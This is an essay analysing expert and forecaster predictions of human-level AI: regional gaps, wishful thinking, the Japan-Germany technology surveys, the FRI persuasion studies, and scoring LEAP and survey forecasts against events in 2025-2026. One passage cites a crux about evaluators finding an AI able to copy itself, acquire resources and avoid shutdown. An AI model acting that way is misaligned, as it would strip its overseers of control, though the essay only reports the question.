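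Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was. Most used games of chance. In a 1951 experiment, children drew from packs containing a known share of picture cards. Almost half expected to draw a picture from a pack with only 10% picture cards when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them one. The effect is weaker in adults, but across 12 samples the odds of predicting an outcome were still about 2.3 times as high when people wanted it.

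The effect of people's wishes almost disappeared when experimenters asked for a probability instead of a prediction, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. A likely reason is that someone who knows half the cards are marked can answer 50% when asked for a probability, but has to choose yes or no when asked for a prediction, and may choose the outcome they want.

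Timeline surveys ask for probabilities, or for the year when a probability is reached, but this result may not apply to them because nobody knows the odds of HLMI the way a player knows the contents of a pack of cards. Experiments on contests, such as dart games and trivia quizzes, are a closer match. In these, Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations on stated probabilities, though that average comes from only five samples with very different results. In the dart games, people rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other side did. In the trivia contest, people were overconfident that a teammate would win the easy categories and underconfident about the hard ones.

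An effect of 0.20 standard deviations is too small to explain the regional gap. The standard errors and group sizes in the 2016 regression suggest that individual timelines had a standard deviation of about 1.25 on the logarithmic scale. A fifth of that is 0.25, which corresponds to timelines about 1.3 times as long. A difference that large might appear if everyone in one region hoped for HLMI and everyone in the other dreaded it. Hopes actually differ between regions by only a few percentage points, so wishful thinking should produce a ratio well below 1.3. The measured ratio was 2.9 between North America and Asia in 2016, and about 1.6 between the rest of the world and Asia in 2023.

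The laboratory figure may be too low. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain wishful thinking when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong, and a forecast for 2060 carries little risk of embarrassment. Experience may not remove the bias either. Massey and colleagues (2011) tracked football fans' predictions through a season and found that desire made the fans more optimistic, and that their optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The researchers had reasoned that experience might help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without reducing their optimism. An AI researcher could likewise be well informed and still too optimistic.

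AI researchers who want HLMI can also bring it closer by working harder on it, so their early forecasts aren't necessarily biased. Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that people can influence for this reason, since a runner who wants to win trains harder. But harder work anywhere brings the date forward for everyone, so it can't explain why forecasts differ between regions.

### Are some cultures more optimistic?

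The best-known evidence on culture and optimism suggests a gap in the opposite direction from the one found in 2016. *Cultural Variation in Unrealistic Optimism* (Heine and Lehman, 1995) compared 196 students in Japan with 90 Canadian students of European descent. The students considered 15 events that might happen to them, ten bad and five good. For some questions, they judged whether their chances were better or worse than those of other students of the same sex. For others, they estimated a percentage chance, either for themselves or for an average student. People are unrealistically optimistic, in this sense, if they collectively expect to do better than their peers, which they can't all do.

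The Canadians showed this bias on all four measures, while the Japanese showed it on only one. The Canadians also thought the good events were more likely than the Japanese did, both for themselves and for other students. If that tendency extended to technology, and researchers saw HLMI as a good event, North Americans would give earlier dates than Asians.

Optimism about one's own future may not extend to forecasts of HLMI. A student who expects an unusually good starting salary is comparing themselves favorably with classmates, whereas HLMI arrives for everybody at once. The same optimism might even lead a North American who sees HLMI as a threat to predict a later date. Japanese students are also a poor proxy for the Asian-educated researchers of 2016, the largest group of whom were educated in China.

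### When Japan and Germany answered the same questions

A large comparison from the early 1990s is more relevant because it asked experts about technology. In 1991 a Japanese government survey asked experts when 1,149 developments would happen, from new materials to space travel. A German team then translated the questions and put nearly all of them to German experts. One aim was to understand how culture influences the assessment of technology (Breiner, Cuhls and Grupp, 1994). *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) compared the final answers of 2,385 Japanese and 857 German experts on 1,146 developments.

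The average expected date was 2006 in both Germany and Japan. The two countries' dates were less than a year apart for 24% of the developments and less than three years apart for 62%. If German expected waits had generally been 1.6 times as long as Japanese ones, the ratio estimated for HLMI in 2023, the national averages would have been about seven years apart.

The German experts answered without knowing the Japanese results, so copying doesn't explain the agreement between the two surveys. Both used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's first answers and can then revise their own. That pulls people towards the average of their own country's panel.

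The survey's format limited how far apart the countries' forecasts could be. Experts chose among five-year blocks ending in 2020, and the analysts counted "not by 2020" as 2021 to 2025, so forecasts of 2030 and 2090 would have looked identical. A gap like the one in 2016, between 30 years and 74, would have mostly disappeared, but the 2023 gap, between roughly 17 years and 28, would still have been visible.

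Where Japanese and German experts differed, neither group was consistently earlier. Japanese experts gave earlier dates in information technology and electronics, and German experts in materials. Kuwahara and colleagues attribute these differences to the state of research in each country. They also warn that specialists tend to be optimistic about developments they are involved in. That bias could make both countries' dates too early without creating a gap between them.

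In a follow-up survey, 405 Japanese and 459 German experts answered questions that the two countries had written together, including 14 about AI (Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*). The two groups' dates mostly agreed again, but in many of the exceptions the Japanese experts gave later dates.

| Development | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
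| Household bins that sort all kinds of refuse | 2013 | 2005 |
| Microbes that clean heavily polluted soil | 2010 | 2003 |
| Tiny medical devices working inside the body | 2013 | 2007 |
| Explaining the neural basis of human language | 2018 | 2014 |
| Explaining how the brains of laboratory animals process information | 2013 | 2018 |

The Japanese experts also tended to give later dates for AI with human-like abilities, such as holding a spoken conversation or recognising photographs as fast as a person. Satoh and colleagues suggest that Japanese researchers had learned how hard such problems are from years of work on recognising handwritten characters. If so, the Japanese experts gave later dates because they were better informed. Neither survey supports a general Asian tendency to expect technology early, although results from Japan and Germany may not apply to China and the United States.

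### Testing optimism directly

The 2023 survey collected each respondent's timeline, region and expectations about AI's outcomes, so its data allow a direct test of whether optimism explains the regional difference in timelines. Of its 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave usable HLMI forecasts and 2,704 answered the question about outcomes, so at least 1,640 gave both answers. An analyst could repeat the 2016 regression on these answers, with and without each person's probability of good outcomes as a variable. If including it barely changed the regional difference, optimism would be a poor explanation for that difference.

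Hope could explain an 11-year gap between Asian-educated researchers and others only if it had an enormous effect on their forecasts. Suppose 60% of Asian-educated researchers are hopeful and 45% of the others are. If hopeful people in both groups expect HLMI ten years sooner than the rest, the groups' average dates will differ by only 1.5 years. To produce an 11-year gap, hopeful people would have to expect HLMI about 73 years sooner than the rest.

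People can expect a good outcome from HLMI without wanting it soon. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace than the current one and 35% a slower one. If wishes shape forecasts, those who chose a faster pace should give earlier dates.

Even this comparison could mislead, because researchers' forecasts can affect what they hope for. A researcher who becomes convinced that HLMI is five years away may start hoping for a slowdown. That would link early dates with a preference for slower progress, and could offset the effect of any wishful thinking in the data. An experiment would avoid this problem by having a random half of the respondents read about the possible benefits of HLMI, and the other half about the possible harms, before giving their dates.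 Detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would take about 800 people, 400 in each group, which is fewer than half the number who gave HLMI forecasts in 2023. Finding out whether the effect differs between regions would take several times as many.

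## Do forecasts converge when information is shared, and who has been right?

People can only learn from a disagreement they know about. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". In the 2016 survey, more than half had answered "not much", and *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) concluded that researchers don't seem to be aware how much their predictions vary.

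Some of the 44% were right, because their forecasts were near the middle of the field. But few researchers are near the middle. If timelines in 2023 were as spread out as in 2016, with HLMI typically 24 years away, about 42% of researchers expected it in 12 to 48 years. So nearly all of the 44% can be right only if "not much" different includes forecasts half or twice as long as the typical one. Many researchers have probably never adjusted their dates in response to anyone else's, so they don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem.

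### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposing views to see whether their views would converge. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. They worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. According to the institute's report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

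Few participants changed their minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so after four months the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high.

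With 172 questions to cover, though, no one could spend very long on the arguments about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study on that subject alone in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, in which the participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would shift people's views of the risk the most.

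| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points and the sceptics hardly moved. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Odds are the better measure here, and the groups' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end.

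The search for cruxes was no more successful. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

A difference in information does not easily explain this result. For evidence alone to produce a 210-fold difference in odds, the concerned group would need to have seen something 210 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and then to have failed to convey it in two months of trying. A more natural explanation is that the groups had different priors, for example about how often a new technology does enormous harm or how much weight a chain of theoretical argument deserves. Distrust could also have this effect. A superforecaster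 who thinks that people go into AI safety because they are already worried will discount what they say, and an expert may discount someone who has never trained a model. The experts may also have had practical knowledge that is hard to put into words.

The two groups agreed on more than the table shows. Both thought it very likely that AI better than people at almost all economically relevant work would exist by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast was 30%, and the concerned group's 40%, when the question covered the next thousand years and counted a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the sceptics' long-run view one of the most thought-provoking findings. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm, although the thousand-year question also counted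 more outcomes.

Neither study compared regions. Both were mostly about risk, and people can change their minds about when HLMI will arrive without changing their minds about extinction. The regional gap is also much smaller, and evidence that would not narrow a 210-fold difference in odds might still narrow a 1.6-fold difference in timelines. Still, the studies make it less likely that circulating the same papers across regions would alone close the gap.

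### News that everyone could see

Events may change forecasters' minds more than arguments do. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level among people who answered both times.

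| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, without an organised debate. The superforecasters, who had expected less from AI, changed their forecasts more, as expected if the experts had already allowed for some of the progress that surprised the superforecasters. The public had access to the same news but barely changed its forecasts, so the gap between the public and the experts widened. News can bring forecasts together only if it reaches people and they find it relevant.

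Anthropic's polls show the same pattern. The share of American adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August 2026 to 44% in late September. During that period, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Researchers' forecasts and what happened

That problem was also a milestone in the researchers' survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when AI, "given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", could solve one without more human input. Their examples included the Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each. The combined forecast put the chance at 50% by 2050, 27 years after the survey and the longest wait for any of its 39 tasks. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a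 December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers that put the date at about 2054.

Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The work closely matches the survey's wording. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes OpenAI's account of setting agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and getting this solution after about 88 hours.

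Whether OpenAI's attempt was made "without more input from humans" is still open to argument. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year working on related problems with heavy use of AI, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his and Alpöge's working sessions, and says he got no answer.

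The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November, is the more famous result but fits the survey question less well because a person contributed throughout. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Anthropic's Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

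A 50% date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, so the miss is better expressed as a probability. A gamma curve of Ana's shape with a median of 27 years gives about a 1.5% chance of arrival within three years. The researchers' averaged curve was more spread out and probably gave a somewhat higher chance, but they clearly thought arrival by 2026 was very unlikely. People who knew the mathematics thought so too. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

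Some other milestones have come later than forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothing shop, but those surveyed in 2023 still thought the task lay ahead. The 2016 group expected AI to take until 2026 to write a good high-school history essay, but chatbots could do so by 2023. AI has roughly tended to progress faster than forecast on work with symbols and slower on some physical work. Since HLMI requires both, the mathematical results are weaker evidence that it will come early than they seem.

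One job in the 2016 survey provides a small first test of the regional forecasts. Researchers with Asian degrees gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 10 years, or by mid-2026. Those with North American degrees gave 20 years. No one has yet demonstrated a machine that can do all of a shop assistant's work better and more cheaply than a person, so the North American forecast looks better so far. But one missed 50% forecast would be weak evidence, and the regional figures for jobs are based on a few dozen people.

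### The LEAP panel

LEAP's forecasts are more recent and more precise, which makes them easier to score.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
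| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | Experts: 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro scores AI models by the share of programming contest problems they solve, and almost no human contestants can solve the hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once, a level the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

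These percentages are imprecise because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems together. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast of 14% was too low for the year, but it is much less certain whether progress was one year ahead of their forecast or five.

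To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 80%. A horizon of three hours refers to tasks that take people three hours, not to how long the model works.

By May the record was within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast for the end of December. If it kept doubling every seven months, the pace their forecast implied, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, roughly double what they expected. Todd, a LEAP panelist who had predicted six hours, wrote in October that this seemed on track.

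LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about the Millennium problems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Their forecast, a 60% chance by 2040, was much earlier than the AI researchers' 2050, partly because LEAP's question also counted substantial assistance to a human mathematician.

Williams reports that even after the Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* adds that they gave a 20% chance by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November 2026.

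Forecasters have sometimes predicted the pace of AI progress accurately. In the survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Most forecasters also expected little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

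Scoring forecasts before they fall due can also mislead, because by 2026 a milestone with a 50% date of 2033 can have arrived early but can't yet be late. Suppose researchers give each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2033, and their probabilities are exactly right. Perhaps four have happened by 2026. If only those four are scored, all of them are early, and the researchers appear to have underestimated progress every time. The fair test is to compare the probabilities people gave for a date that has already passed with everything that had and had not happened by then.

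### Accuracy by group

Many of the persuasion tournament's forecasts can be checked because the questions had fixed dates. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
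| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions. But progress was faster than expected every time, so we can't tell from these questions whether the experts understood AI better or just expect rapid progress in everything.

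Climate technology progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the results don't come from the same individuals being optimistic about everything, but a tendency to expect a lot from one's own field would explain both.

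The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

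The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were also all close to zero. The tournament therefore gives very little help in settling a dispute about the 2040s by asking whoever did best on the 2020s.

Todd extends the comparison to the heads of AI companies. He finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The assessment is informal, because leaders make many loose statements and the result depends on which ones Todd counted. If it is right, company leaders were close to the truth but still expected progress too early, even though it was faster than almost everyone else had forecast.

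### Scoring regions and employers

No one appears to have scored the researcher surveys by region or by employer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the answers to study how analysts should fit curves to them and combine the results. His work makes a regional score easier to produce, because *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points to open-source code that anyone can run on the data. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised 2023 responses.

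The 2016 survey is the best place to start because ten years have now passed. Half of its respondents saw the fixed-years framing and gave the probability that each task would be feasible within 10 years, or by mid-2026. An analyst can score those answers without fitting a curve. Judges who had not seen the forecasts would first use the full wording of each question to decide which of the 32 tasks had become feasible by then. The analyst would then calculate discrimination for each region, which is the average probability its members gave to the tasks that had become feasible minus the average they gave to the rest.

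Each person saw a random selection of tasks, so neither region had an easier set. But the sample is small. The roughly 176 people in that half forecast four tasks each, which gives at most about 700 forecasts, including roughly 215 from researchers with Asian degrees and 180 from those with North American ones. If individual answers vary by about 30 percentage points, a difference in discrimination would have to exceed about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. The analysis also requires each person's region, which the 2016 team may need to supply if it removed that information to protect anonymity.

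The 2023 survey is much larger, with around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, but its ten-year answers can't be scored until October 2033. Scoring it now would require estimating a three-year probability from a fitted curve, and that part of the curve depends heavily on the shape the analyst chose. Publishing the maths forecast by region would still be worthwhile. If researchers educated in Asia had given 35 years and those educated in North America 20, that would be evidence against the idea that the Asian group forecasts earlier dates for everything.

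Such a result could not show that either group knew more. Suppose one region had given a Millennium problem a 6% chance of being solved by 2026 and the other 2%. A solution would favour the first region's forecasts by three to one, whether its members understood something about AI and mathematics or simply gave higher probabilities to every task on the list. The proofs of 2026 would also hardly count as separate successes. As with the invented groups C and D, the evidence of knowledge would be whether a region had given lower probabilities to the tasks that AI did not achieve.

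There is less data on employers. The 2023 responses distinguish industry from academia, but industry includes thousands of companies that have never trained a leading model. The institute could separately score the 20 LEAP panelists who work at leading AI companies, and it has said it wants to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe.

Ninety-one percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, a forecast that anyone will be able to check. They answered a few days before 15 August 2026, the date Buckmaster gives for his and Alpöge's breakthrough on fluid flow, so they can't have based their answers on inside knowledge of that result. If the discovery comes on time, they will have been right and most of the public wrong. But that would be little evidence that they can predict which discoveries are coming, because nearly all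 of them gave the same answer to a single question. Anthropic could test this by asking them now to forecast 50 smaller results, some likely and some unlikely, and sealing the answers for a year.
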